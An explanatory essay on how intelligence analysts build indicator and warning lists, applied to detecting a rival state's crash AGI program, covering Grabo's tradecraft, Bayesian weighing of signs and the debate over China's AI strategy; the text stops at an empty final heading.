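# Indicators and Warning Lists for a Rival State's Crash AGI Program

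## What an indicator list is and how intelligence services build one

An indicator list is a set of observable signs, written down in advance, that intelligence analysts watch for evidence that a rival has begun something dangerous. American agencies began writing such lists in about 1948 to detect Soviet preparations for war, and the Soviet KGB later kept its own, known as RYAN, to detect preparations for a Western nuclear strike. Analysts could use the same tool to watch for a newer danger, a state-backed rush to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have proposed a "watchboard" of this kind for Chinese AI. Most published writing on this danger concerns China, though a Chinese analyst could draw up much the same list for the United States. Either analyst would need to determine whether the rival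 is making a crash push for AGI or supporting an AI industry the way governments support shipbuilding and solar panels.

AGI means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and the choice of definition changes what belongs on a list. An analyst who expects AGI to come from ever larger language models will watch purchases of chips and electricity, while one who expects it to come from brain-inspired research will watch laboratories and journals. A *crash AGI program* is an urgent effort to reach AGI that a state directs, concentrates in few hands and puts ahead of other goals. *Industrial policy* is state support for an industry through subsidies, plans, procurement and protection, without a single crash goal. A government pursuing either one will pay for data centers and make speeches about AI, so outsiders can easily confuse the two. A *false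 alarm* is a warning of a program that does not exist, and a *miss* is a failure to warn of one that does.

Analysts keep an indicator list to give *strategic warning*, which is a judgment that a rival is preparing a major threatening step, delivered to decision-makers in time for them to act. The term was first used mainly for military attack. Langan-Riekhof and Lin (2026) extend it to emerging technologies in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, arguing that once a technology has spread, it may be too late to shape its use.

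Analysts need to word their question carefully before they put any signs on the list. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a training guide for analysts, gives "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as an example of a badly framed question, because it assumes that Iraq has WMD. "How far along is China's secret AGI project?" likewise assumes that the project exists.

### Grabo's method

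Cynthia Grabo believed her book *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) was the first attempt by a working analyst to describe in writing how warning is done. She worked in US intelligence from 1942 to 1980 and specialized in warning from 1949. The book condenses three classified volumes she wrote in the early 1970s.

She distinguishes an *indicator* from an *indication*, terms that outsiders often confuse. An indicator is a step that the rival should or may take, whether analysts know it from experience or only from theory. An indication is information that the rival is taking that step. For example, "The state merges its leading AI labs" is an indicator, and a leaked merger order would be an indication of it.

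The earliest American lists treated the communist world as a single bloc and barely distinguished Soviet from Chinese behavior. During the 1950s analysts and field commands wrote special lists for Southeast Asia, the Taiwan Strait and Berlin, mostly for their own use. From the late 1950s the agencies tried to replace these with single, jointly agreed lists, and after the Sino-Soviet split they wrote separate ones for the Soviet Union and China. Lists for AGI also need to be specific to each country, since an order that would be extraordinary in Washington may be routine in Beijing.

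Compilers drew their items from logic and long precedent, from the rival's doctrine, and from its conduct in recent crises. Logically, any attacker must supply its forces, move or at least alert them, and issue the order. Doctrine added detail, and Grabo credits most refinements of the lists to growing knowledge of how each rival organized its forces. Analysts had fewer chances to observe a rival in a real crisis, but Grabo thought no amount of theory could replace those observations. US analysts revised several items after watching the Soviet Union prepare its August 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. A crisis that subsided without an attack was less useful, because nobody could be sure afterwards which of the observed moves had been preparations for war.

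For AGI, these sources are very uneven. Logic is still useful, because training a leading model requires chips, electricity and skilled people. Plans and speeches provide a rough form of doctrine. But no state has completed a crash AGI program and left a record for analysts to study, so the compiler has to borrow from crash programs for nuclear weapons and missiles and hope that an AGI program would be similar.

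The lists grew long because general items are of little use to the people who collect information. An attaché asked to watch for "mobilization of manpower" would not know what to look for, so a list might break that item into a dozen or more specific actions. Agencies sometimes issued a short list of the most critical items alongside the full one.

Compilers also used to sort items into long-range, intermediate and short-range preparations. This was sensible in theory, but they gave it up because events often didn't follow that order. Some of the Soviet units that entered Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 had mobilized and moved to the border on 7–8 May, then stayed there for more than three months. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet Union made all its preparations in a few days. Reports could also arrive so late that a step that seemed new was already weeks old. And some preparations, such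 as a program to build large numbers of submarines, began so far ahead of any possible war that analysts doubted their relevance and dropped them from their lists. New power plants on an AGI list raise the same doubt.

### How much to expect from a list

Grabo cautioned that even a great national mobilization may involve only a small fraction of the steps on a comprehensive indicator list, and that collectors will see only a fraction of those. She still wanted the list to include items that are hard to see, in case a collector happened to spot one. Her example of how much a state can hide is the Soviet deployment to Cuba in 1962. Thousands of troops left the Soviet Union with the equipment of entire missile regiments, and no rumor of the movement reached the West. American analysts learned of it almost entirely from what they saw at sea and in Cuba.

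Quiet periods can mislead analysts in a different way. Analysts who report every day that a rival's forces are in their normal state will nearly always be right, because by her estimate things are fairly normal about 95 percent of the time. They would have much the same record with no current information at all. Their accuracy comes from the *base rate*, which is how often the feared event occurs in comparable cases, before anyone considers a new sign.

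She writes that "the mere ticking off of items on an indicator list has never produced warning" and never will. Collectors in the field tended to leave the list in the safe. Analysts at headquarters seldom opened it, and those who had helped write it hardly needed to. She thought much of the list's value came from writing it, which forced specialists to work through, step by step, what the rival would have to do.

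She thought more highly of the *indications chronology*. Here the analyst lists every event, rumor or alleged plan that might bear on the rival's intentions, ordered by when it happened rather than when it was reported. Each entry is brief and includes a note on how far to trust it. The analyst also records their own side's moves, since the rival may be reacting to them. For example, a sudden Chinese purchase of AI chips may mean something different if it follows a new American export control. Steps that looked unrelated when they were reported may turn out to have started in the same week. The analyst can also enter odd reports that fit no category on the indicator list.

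Critics complained that chronologies lump together unrelated events that merely happened at the same time. Grabo grants that a careless analyst can do this, but replies that once a crisis is over, more of the information nearly always proves relevant than most people had thought. Her reply relies heavily on crises that led to a real event. Analysts rarely review the ones that came to nothing, so the coincidences in them go unrecorded. Her own book describes a feared invasion that didn't happen. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, the officials who had been slowest to expect it became the most afraid that Romania was next, though there was almost no evidence of a Soviet build-up on Romania's border.

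### Reading intentions from capabilities

An old military rule says that intelligence officers should estimate an enemy's capabilities, not its intentions. Grabo accepts the rule for a commander in the field but thinks it is hopeless at the national level, because presidents and legislators want to know what is going to happen and judge the agencies by how well they predict it.

She also disputes the belief behind the rule, that capabilities are easy to measure and intentions impossible to know. Before the offensive of November 1950, China had probably deployed at least twice as many troops to Manchuria as most estimates allowed. In Vietnam, analysts could often forecast a Communist offensive several days ahead but were unsure what the attacking units could do.

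She argues that intentions can be inferred from a military build-up because states do not ordinarily pay for a great increase in combat power without expecting to use it. An extraordinary build-up is therefore often the best single evidence of intent. Her example is the Allied build-up in Britain in the spring of 1944, which gave the German high command good reason to expect an attack across the Channel. She treats the inference as only probable, and would also ask whether the leaders are committed to the objective, whether force could achieve it, whether their political options have run out, and whether they can tolerate the risk.

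This argument transfers poorly to AI. An army massed on a border has few uses apart from attack or the threat of it, and it costs money every day it sits there. A cluster, meaning a large group of AI chips connected to work on one task, can make money for its owner, who can rent it out, run chatbots on it or train models to sell. The build-up still matters, since a crash program that depends on computing power cannot run without enough of it, but analysts need other evidence that the state intends to start one.

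### Korea, 1950

Good analysis can also fail because nobody acts on it. Grabo's main example is the Chinese intervention in the Korean War. North Korea had invaded the South in June 1950, and by October American and other UN forces under General Douglas MacArthur were driving north toward the Chinese border. On 3 October Chinese officials told India's ambassador that China would enter the war if those forces crossed the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas. When MacArthur and President Truman met on Wake Island on 15 October, both had assessments that China was unlikely to intervene. About 26 October US forces detected Chinese troops in Korea. The Chinese attacked, inflicted heavy losses on several regiments, and broke off in early November.

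On 15 November the interagency committee that judged enemy intentions reached a conclusion that she calls a substantial warning, though less loud and clear than it might have been. According to a history reproduced on Korean War Online, MacArthur also heard on 16 November that China had probably put twelve divisions into Korea, and three days later that its leaders seemed to be preparing their people psychologically for war. On 24 November, according to Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu*, he told the US ambassador in Seoul that there were only 25,000 Chinese troops in the country. The main attack came on the night of 26–27 November. According to the CIA (1988), thirty Chinese divisions attacked, while American charts showed twelve.

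According to Grabo, people remember the episode as a great intelligence failure because no one had ordered a halt to the advance or prepared defenses against a Chinese offensive. In *Chinese Communist Intervention in the Korean War*, a US Army thesis, Bremer blames MacArthur for failing or refusing to accept the key indicators he had.

The analysts' own record was more mixed than this suggests. According to declassified files reported by LAist, the CIA told the White House on 12 October that it saw "no convincing indication" of a coming Chinese intervention. Its analysts failed to understand what the Chinese troop movements meant even after they began. Grabo is also not a neutral witness, because she was a warning specialist defending her own profession. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects in general to sorting warnings into successes and failures. Korea supports that objection,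 because some analysts reached the right judgment, but they did so late and in hedged language, and it never changed the mind of the one general who could have stopped the advance.

Grabo holds that warning does not exist until the policymaker has received it and recognized it as a warning. A National Intelligence University monograph on the theory of warning (2024) likewise counts communication among the term's core meanings, along with mission and mindset. Anyone building an AGI list therefore has to establish who will receive the warning and what that person could do about it, since the response is less obvious than ordering forces to halt an advancing army.

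### Lists for rival explanations

The lists Grabo describes assume that a state preparing for war will take certain steps, which analysts should work out in advance. They don't account for how often the same state would take those steps for some other reason. Later guidance tries to correct this. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* teaches analysts to write a separate list for each competing hypothesis, so that they watch for signs of the innocent explanation as well as the alarming one. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes a similar method, in which the analyst names every reasonable explanation at the start and tests them against one another. For AI, analysts would need separate lists for at least a crash program, industrial policy and ordinary competition among companies, and many items would appear on all of them.

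Those shared items have low *diagnosticity*, which is how well a sign separates one explanation from another. Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides, gives a procedure for weeding them out:

1. Write the scenarios across the top of a grid and the candidate signs down the side.
2. Rate each sign under each scenario, on a scale from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely" to appear.
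3. Move the signs that discriminate best to the top, and discard those with few "unlikely" ratings.

A minister's speech promising leadership in AI would rate "highly likely" in every column, so analysts drop it from the list. They keep a decree moving the best researchers from competing firms into one closed institute, because it would be likely under a crash program and unlikely otherwise.

The slides also define an indicator more strictly than Grabo does, as a set of conditions that would be very unlikely to occur together unless the suspicion were true. Their signs of a drug laboratory include covered windows, fans running in cold weather, high electricity bills and bulk purchases of acetone. Very few innocent households show all of these signs, though many have high electricity bills.

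In its slides, Pherson Associates says a good indicator should be observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. For a secret program, it is hard to find indicators that are both observable and unique, because the program's managers work hardest to hide the signs that would give it away. Pherson Associates adds that targets learn the indicators and adapt. Publishing a list makes that easier.

Evidence that such techniques improve analysis is thin. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, by Artner, Girven and Bruce, found that the agencies had made little effort to test whether they work. The few experiments it cited gave mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of two trials with military analysts and did little in the other. In a 2004 experiment, the competing-hypotheses method reduced confirmation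 bias (the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes) only among participants with no professional intelligence background. Artner and colleagues also warn that the techniques are unlikely to help once they turn into box-checking, a point close to Grabo's about ticking off lists.

### Bayes' rule and the weight of one sign

The ratings in the grid are a rough version of a calculation that analysts can do exactly, if they are willing to put numbers on their beliefs. The *likelihood ratio* of a sign is the probability of seeing it if a crash program exists, divided by the probability of seeing it if none exists. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is then a single multiplication:

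odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst starts with a 5 percent probability that a rival has a crash AGI program and treats ordinary industrial policy as the only alternative. The starting odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The analyst then sees a possible sign of a crash program, such as a large new state fund for AI, and would expect that sign in 90 percent of crash programs and 45 percent of ordinary industrial policies. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.45 = 2. The odds become 2 to 19, which is a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5 percent.

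Out of 1,000 situations like this one, 50 would be crash programs, and 45 of those would show the sign. The other 950 would be industrial policy, and about 428 of those would show it too. So of the roughly 473 cases that show the sign, only 45, or just under 10 percent, would be crash programs. Many people would guess a far higher share because nine in ten crash programs show the sign.

Raising the probability of a crash program from 5 percent to 50 percent would take a likelihood ratio of 19. A sign that appears in 38 percent of crash programs and 2 percent of industrial policies has that ratio, even though most crash programs don't show it. Analysts choosing items for a list should therefore care more about how rarely a sign appears without a crash program than about how often it appears with one. Combining several signs takes more care, since many of them have a common cause.

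Not seeing a sign is also evidence. If the analyst could be sure of noticing the state fund and no fund appeared, the likelihood ratio would be 0.10 / 0.55, and the probability would drop from 5 percent to just under 1 percent. If collectors would miss half of all such funds, not seeing one would lower the probability only to about 3.6 percent. Grabo's point about how little collectors see therefore matters here, because failing to detect a well-hidden activity is very weak evidence that it is absent.

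She reports two attempts to apply the method to past crises. With the evidence on Korea, it gave odds of 3 to 1 in favor of a major Chinese intervention as of mid-November 1950. She thought the best-informed warning analysts would have gone as high as 5 to 1. With the evidence on Cuba, it gave odds of more than 3 to 1 against strategic missiles in mid-September 1962 and even odds by the end of the first week of October, a week before the US discovered them. She did not put too much weight on either result, since people who do the calculation afterwards are free of the pressure and confusion analysts faced at the time and may leave out the false reports. People who start from different odds will also tend to finish with different odds, even if they read the new evidence the same way. And an analyst who dislikes the emerging result can adjust the ratios until the answer feels right.

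The odds alone do not determine whether to warn. Grabo compares an even chance that a country will finish a road to its border within a year with an even chance that it will attack. Only the second is an emergency. Whether 9.5 percent is enough to raise an alarm about an AGI program depends on how much harm a false alarm or a miss would do.

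## Is China already running a state AGI program? The two main readings

The 5 percent in the worked example was an arbitrary starting point. An analyst of the real case would start with what China specialists believe, but they disagree. Some hold that the Chinese leadership has made AGI a central goal of the state. Others see an ambitious industrial policy for AI and thousands of companies competing for customers. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the disagreement as a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic. It addresses the question because American talk of an AI race assumes that China is racing too.

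### AGI as a goal of the state

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Matthew Johnson (2025) argues that AGI is a top-priority project within a technology planning system that the Communist Party is steadily centralizing. Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, says the Party treats frontier research and *diffusion*, the spread of AI through the ordinary economy, as two "inseparable pillars" of one project. He was answering commentators who thought Beijing cared only about diffusion. In his account, diffusion brings growth, commercial returns and political legitimacy, while frontier research is meant to give China general-purpose models that it controls itself.

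Johnson traces the goal through eight years of policy. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, made theories of general AI a research target in a national plan. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that China needed disruptive breakthroughs at the frontier of AI. From 2020 local governments pursued AGI by name. Beijing's city government backed an AGI institute, and in 2023 it published measures to pool computing power and explore new routes to AGI. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held AGI competitions, and some winners in Anhui could get multimillion-dollar subsidies if they set up in the province. Shanghai announced its own AGI program in April 2025, a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that many saw as China's first credible breakthrough at the frontier.

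Johnson thinks AGI then became part of national planning. In June 2025 the industry ministry met to discuss using general models in manufacturing. In August the State Council issued its "AI+" plan, which has milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Under what the Party calls the "new national system", the state builds computing centers, funds research and sets standards for testing models, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products on a large scale.

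The AI+ plan is weaker evidence than Johnson suggests. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, points out that the plan never refers directly to AGI. Johnson infers that AGI is the goal from the plan's emphasis on large models and on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes the plan's 2030 target as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy. China could meet that target with models far short of AGI.

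The two pillars also make Johnson's thesis hard to test. If diffusion is part of the AGI project, then every subsidy for factory software counts as evidence for the thesis. An analyst who thought China was pursuing only industrial policy would have expected most of the same plans, competitions and computing centers, so the likelihood ratio of this evidence is not much above 1.

Johnson describes China's pursuit of AGI as part of the wider planned economy, not a "quixotic moonshot", and he doesn't claim that China has a crash program. A crash program would be concentrated in few hands and put ahead of other goals, while the effort he describes is spread over ministries, provinces and private companies and advances alongside diffusion. An analyst could accept his whole argument and still judge a crash program unlikely. The reason to worry would be that a state already planning for AGI could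 start a crash program faster.

### BIGAI and Wuhan

Better evidence for a state goal comes from institutes that exist to build AGI. In 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which opened in 2020. According to Johnson, BIGAI's backers include the city government and the national ministries of science and education. Its director is Zhu Songchun, a computer vision researcher who used to work at the University of California, Los Angeles. CSET found that BIGAI had recruited about 30 leading scientists educated at top American and British universities.

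BIGAI draws on the study of the brain and cognition instead of building very large language models, hoping to get general intelligence from much less data. Its slogan is "small data, big task". Zhu told senior state bodies that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", China's Cold War effort to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. A scientist asking the state for support has a reason to make that comparison, and it doesn't show that the officials agreed.

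*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two related projects in Wuhan, a large inland city. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the electronics company Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI". The institute and Huawei also helped develop Zidong Taichu, a large model that works with several kinds of data and runs in the city's AI computing center. In November 2022 Peking University opened an institute in the same zone, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build what it calls a large-scale social simulator.

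The simulator is a virtual society of millions of people, built from data on individuals, groups and public services. City officials are supposed to use it to monitor population flows and try out policies. Zhu also sees it as a route to AGI, because he thinks real intelligence requires *embodiment*, which means learning by acting in a physical environment or a close simulation of one. A language model, by contrast, learns from a fixed body of text. The developers also give the AI values meant to motivate it to explore and to keep what it learns acceptable to the Party. Hannas and colleagues describe the intended result as a loop in which the AI helps run the city, learns from doing so and then runs it better. They expect Beijing to extend the system to other cities if it shows promise, since Chinese technology programs usually start with a local demonstration.

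These projects show that Chinese state bodies pay for research aimed at AGI, but they look small for a crash program, at least by the standards of language models. Wuhan's AI computing center reached 400 petaflops in September 2024 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second) and was serving about 300 companies. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, delivers about one petaflop at the precision commonly used for training, so the center had the power of roughly 400 H100s if its figure uses the same precision. American data centers are deploying hundreds of thousands of AI chips, according to Chan's 2026 testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

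Zhu's supporters could reply that a method designed to need little data may not need a giant cluster either. But the Chinese models that compete with the best American ones come from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, so a government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably start with them.

### Industrial policy and rival companies

Chan studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution. In *China is running multiple AI races*, which Brookings published in March 2026, he argues that Chinese companies are competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and physical integration.

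Efficiency means getting more out of scarce chips. Many Chinese labs build "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text. They also store the numbers inside a model less precisely (quantization), and Alibaba's version can halve the memory a model needs. Some labs have trained their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). Chan thinks distillation explains only part of their progress, because the labs' technical reports contain innovations that American researchers recognize as real.

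Most leading Chinese labs let anyone download their models for free and hope to sell services around them. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, downloads of Chinese models have overtaken those of American ones. Chinese companies are also building AI into physical products, including robotaxis, delivery drones, phones that can order dinner, and humanoid robots. One company, Unitree, says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

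Chan attributes this pattern partly to necessity. American export controls limit the supply of advanced chips, and Chinese companies have much less money than American ones. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The AI+ plan and the latest five-year plan also steer companies toward factories, hospitals and robots.

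He gives several reasons why officials would not want a crash program. They are unsure that today's methods lead to AGI. They don't seem to think that the first country to reach it would gain a permanent advantage, and some Chinese researchers expect to catch up quickly once someone else has proved that a method works. Officials also compare AI to electricity or the internet, where a country gains by using the technology well.

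Chan's account fits the government better than it fits the companies. In March he wrote that AGI is less discussed in Chinese AI companies, "with some exceptions". But a month earlier he had quoted or described the heads of most of the leading labs (DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba) talking about reaching it.

*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a September 2025 essay in The Wire China by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke, makes a similar case about the leadership. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that most influential policy advisers in China see current AI as a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it. Top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and it isn't clear that they want it. They want AI to bring growth that no longer depends on cheap exports. The essay also cites a 2025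 law that promises private companies stronger protection, which the two see as a possible move away from state-led innovation.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project for AGI. This is useful evidence against a program built on huge clusters, because outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing one. It is much weaker evidence against a small program using methods like Zhu's. The Wire China essay also argues that American companies use the specter of Chinese AGI to resist regulation, which may be true but isn't evidence about what China is doing.

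### Competition inside China

David Lin's *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026) gives the most detailed account of competition among China's AI companies. Lin is a former CIA analyst who now advises the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. He counts 5,100 AI firms in China and argues that market forces have driven the country's progress as much as state direction has. Chinese commentators call the rivalry among these firms *neijuan*, or involution, meaning competition so fierce that it leaves everyone worse off.

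In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days, and the price wars were still going on two years later. Companies also offer millions to hire away each other's best researchers. More than thirty provincial governments back their own favored companies, sometimes against those from neighboring provinces and often in tension with Beijing's priorities. In 2025 the central government launched a campaign against "involution", or self-defeating competition, asking companies to compete on quality instead of price.

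A state running a crash program would be unlikely to tolerate price wars and poaching, because it would want the best researchers working together and the scarcest chips in one place. Both are therefore better evidence against such a program than official silence about AGI, which a government could easily maintain while running one.

But Lin doesn't think the companies are free of the state. He describes Beijing as letting them compete and then bringing the winners closer to the state. DeepSeek began as a side project of a hedge fund and at first avoided outside investors. By June 2026 it was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by a state-backed AI fund, and it had adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei chips. Lin attributes this more to DeepSeek's need for computing power than to a wish to align itself with the government. In April 2026 Chinese regulators also ordered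 Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, the first time Beijing had used its foreign-investment security rules to unwind a completed acquisition. The decision fits poorly with the Wire China essay's suggestion that state control was loosening.

So the competition Lin describes could end in consolidation without anyone planning it. An analyst who saw several labs come under state ownership in 2027 would need to ask whether the government had started a crash program or had rescued companies that ran out of money and chips.

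### Could Beijing be hiding a program?

Chan addresses this possibility by noting that local governments, state institutes and company founders all talk openly about AGI, and that a government trying to hide its interest would probably have told them to stop. That is a fair point about general interest, but a government can let people talk about AGI and still conceal a particular project.

His evidence from Beijing's actions is better. If Beijing were running a crash program, he argues, it would import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could, take over data centers from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and stop labs from giving away their best models. In February 2026 it was instead limiting chip imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, leaving the big data centers with their owners, and promoting open models.

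The evidence since then is more mixed. Lin reported in June that Beijing was still blocking companies from buying American chips they could legally have imported. This is strong evidence against a program whose leaders expect AGI within a few years, but much weaker evidence against one with a longer timeline, because a state that wanted to reach AGI without foreign suppliers might accept fewer chips now to build up its own industry.

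DigiChina's *Forum* on the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, describes the central government as reasserting control over where new data center capacity goes. It explains this as an attempt to stop local officials from wasting money on data centers that nobody needs. This coordination falls well short of seizing computing power for one project.

China's policy on open models may be changing. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese lab leaders at the 2026 World AI Conference reported no government pressure to close their models. But press reports indicated that Beijing was considering limiting exports of the most advanced ones. Such limits would be the kind of sign Chan describes, but a weak one, since a government might also impose them to protect commercial secrets or to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

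Chan does see a crash effort in China, but in semiconductors. He told Congress that China is pursuing a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make nearly every part of the chip supply chain at home. Huawei coordinates much of the work, and the five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls. Anyone watching for an AGI program could mistake this effort for one, since it could also involve urgent orders, secret laboratories and large sums of state money. China has reasons to want independence in chips that have nothing to do with AGI.

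### Views from late 2026

Jacob Stokes takes a position between the two readings in *Superpowers and AGI* (Center for a New American Security, August 2026). He considers four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concludes that it is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. Stokes thinks AGI is rising on Beijing's list of AI priorities, but that it doesn't guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley's and may never do so.

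If Stokes is right, several explanations can be partly true at once, so a grid with one column for each will mislead analysts. They would do better to ask whether the mix of explanations is changing, and how fast.

Interviews in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) suggest that Chinese attitudes toward AGI are changing, mainly in the companies. Thompson, an American journalist, reports that experts have become less certain that China is not "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AGI is coming and worth building. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appeared devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese firms are more serious than most people believe about AGI and about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, though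 he called this an outlier's view.

The government looks different in the same interviews. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that AI is now by far the technology Chinese leaders care about most, but that Xi sees it as a way to improve a huge number of industries. He said that Chinese leaders, unlike American ones, do not tend to ask whether each new development means AGI is close.

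Thompson also quotes an essay by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge gradually, through robots and feedback from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine a sudden intelligence explosion in software. If so, the robots in Chan's account may be part of how Chinese scientists expect to reach AGI, much as Johnson's two pillars would suggest. Qian warns that each country expects AGI to come from what it already has, and so may fail to recognize what the other is building.

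By November some official language had changed too. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Some readers took this as the journal's opinion, not a change of policy. Leaders who take that danger seriously might start a crash program to control the technology first, or might slow down, so the warning doesn't clearly favor either reading. The same post says the company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

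Overall, the evidence up to December 2026 supports the second reading of the government, that it is promoting an industry. Nobody has published good evidence of a crash program. But the evidence weighs strongly against the idea that Chinese companies have little interest in AGI.

### Where the readings part

The two camps agree on most of the events. They disagree about how to interpret them, chiefly on these questions:

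- Who directs the labs? When Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty, Johnson took it as a sign of what the Party-state believes. On Lin's account of the market, it could just as well be one company's ambition. State investment in DeepSeek doesn't settle the matter, because a lab short of chips would seek it anyway. An order telling a lab what to build, or moving its researchers to another lab, would be much stronger evidence of direction.

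- Where do chips and power go? Johnson sees a national system of computing centers that supports frontier models. Chan sees scattered data centers that officials are trying to use more efficiently. The fact to look for is whether one project is getting a large share of the best chips while commercial companies go without.

- What does the money buy? Johnson counts Anhui's competition and subsidies as local work toward a national AGI goal. Lin notes that the province's own AI development plan gives competition with other regions as the reason for its investments. Money for robots is harder to classify, since it could pay for better factories, for research toward AGI, or for both.

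- What do official words mean? Translators render the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* sometimes as "artificial general intelligence" and sometimes as "general artificial intelligence", as GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* explains. Johnson reads it as AGI. Chan thinks officials usually mean AI that can handle many kinds of task, in which case a good number of the local "AGI" plans on Johnson's list are ordinary plans for large models.

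## The case for building a dedicated watch on foreign AGI programs

Some of these disputes depend on facts that an observer could collect over time, such as whether officials are moving researchers between labs or giving one project most of the best chips. Some researchers therefore want governments to pay a permanent team to gather this evidence, rather than draw conclusions from scattered reports. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) built a pilot, the CSET "watchboard".

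Hannas and colleagues argue that a dedicated watch would guard against both missed threats and false alarms. China sought a "first mover advantage" in its 2017 AI plan, and if advanced AI can help build better AI, the leader's margin might keep growing. But Americans who take such plans at face value might support a crash program of their own against a threat that doesn't exist. Hannas and colleagues write that this has already nearly happened at least once with AI, and they expect accurate data to make it less likely.

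Some of their other reasons have little to do with warning. They want the team to report harmful technology transfers to the authorities, and they suggest sharing its findings with American companies. They also say they started with China partly because Chinese topics are the easiest to get funded. This exposes a weakness in the plan, because a team whose funding depends on concern about China has little incentive to report that nothing is happening.

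### How the watchboard works

Hannas and colleagues avoid the term AGI because they think it ties the subject too closely to human intelligence. They instead track "general AI", meaning broadly capable software that can act on its own in unfamiliar situations, whether or not it matches people. They follow work on mainstream machine learning, AI modeled on the brain, and brain-computer interfaces.

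The core of the system is a relational database, which stores people, institutions and the links between them in connected tables. The team began with about 30 Chinese organizations, then added Chinese speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at institutes for brain-inspired AI, and researchers who had published relevant papers in Chinese academic journals. Much of the work is cleaning the data so that two spellings of a name aren't recorded as two people. Analysts can then map who works where, who writes with whom and who cites whom.

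The team also wrote three lists, because a database alone doesn't provide warning. One list contains general indicators, many of them very broad, such as "investment decisions" and "hardware advances (in general)". Any country with an AI industry will show these. One of the more useful items is "'Disappearance' of significant researchers or lines of research", because a state that moves its best people into a closed project will probably stop them from publishing. "'Black' AI programs" is hardly an indicator, since a hidden program is what the rest of the list is supposed to reveal.

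Another list names research areas that deserve attention, including "embodiment and motivation research", "whole brain emulation ('mind uploading')" and "creating or stealing an 'AGI roadmap'". The last list pairs English keywords with Chinese ones, from "common sense" and "lifelong learning" to "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in AI ability. The team expected to keep it at 100 to 200 terms, including the names of selected scientists.

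To produce alerts, analysts use the first two lists to generate search terms for the third. Software periodically searches for these terms on the internet, including news feeds, in a large collection of scholarly papers, and in the team's database. It removes duplicate results and passes the rest to a researcher, who decides what to follow up and what to add to the database. It also plots how often each term appears in the news, so that a sudden rise is easy to see.

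The results depend heavily on the keywords, and some of the published ones are wrong. "Architecture search", a method for designing neural networks automatically, appears as *jianzhu sousuo*, which uses the word for the architecture of buildings. Chinese AI researchers normally write *jiagou sousuo*, so the search would miss most of their papers on the subject. "Intelligence explosion" appears as *zhishi baozha*, which means "knowledge explosion". Hannas and colleagues call the lists a first attempt and invite experts to improve them.

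A larger difficulty is that the lists in the July 2022 study were meant to show who in China was taking what steps toward general AI, not whether the state had started a crash program. Most of the keywords would turn up in ordinary university research. They have also become less informative since the study came out, a few months before ChatGPT. Now that the heads of most leading Chinese labs talk openly about AGI, an analyst learns very little from a new mention of it.

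### Xiamen and Wuhan

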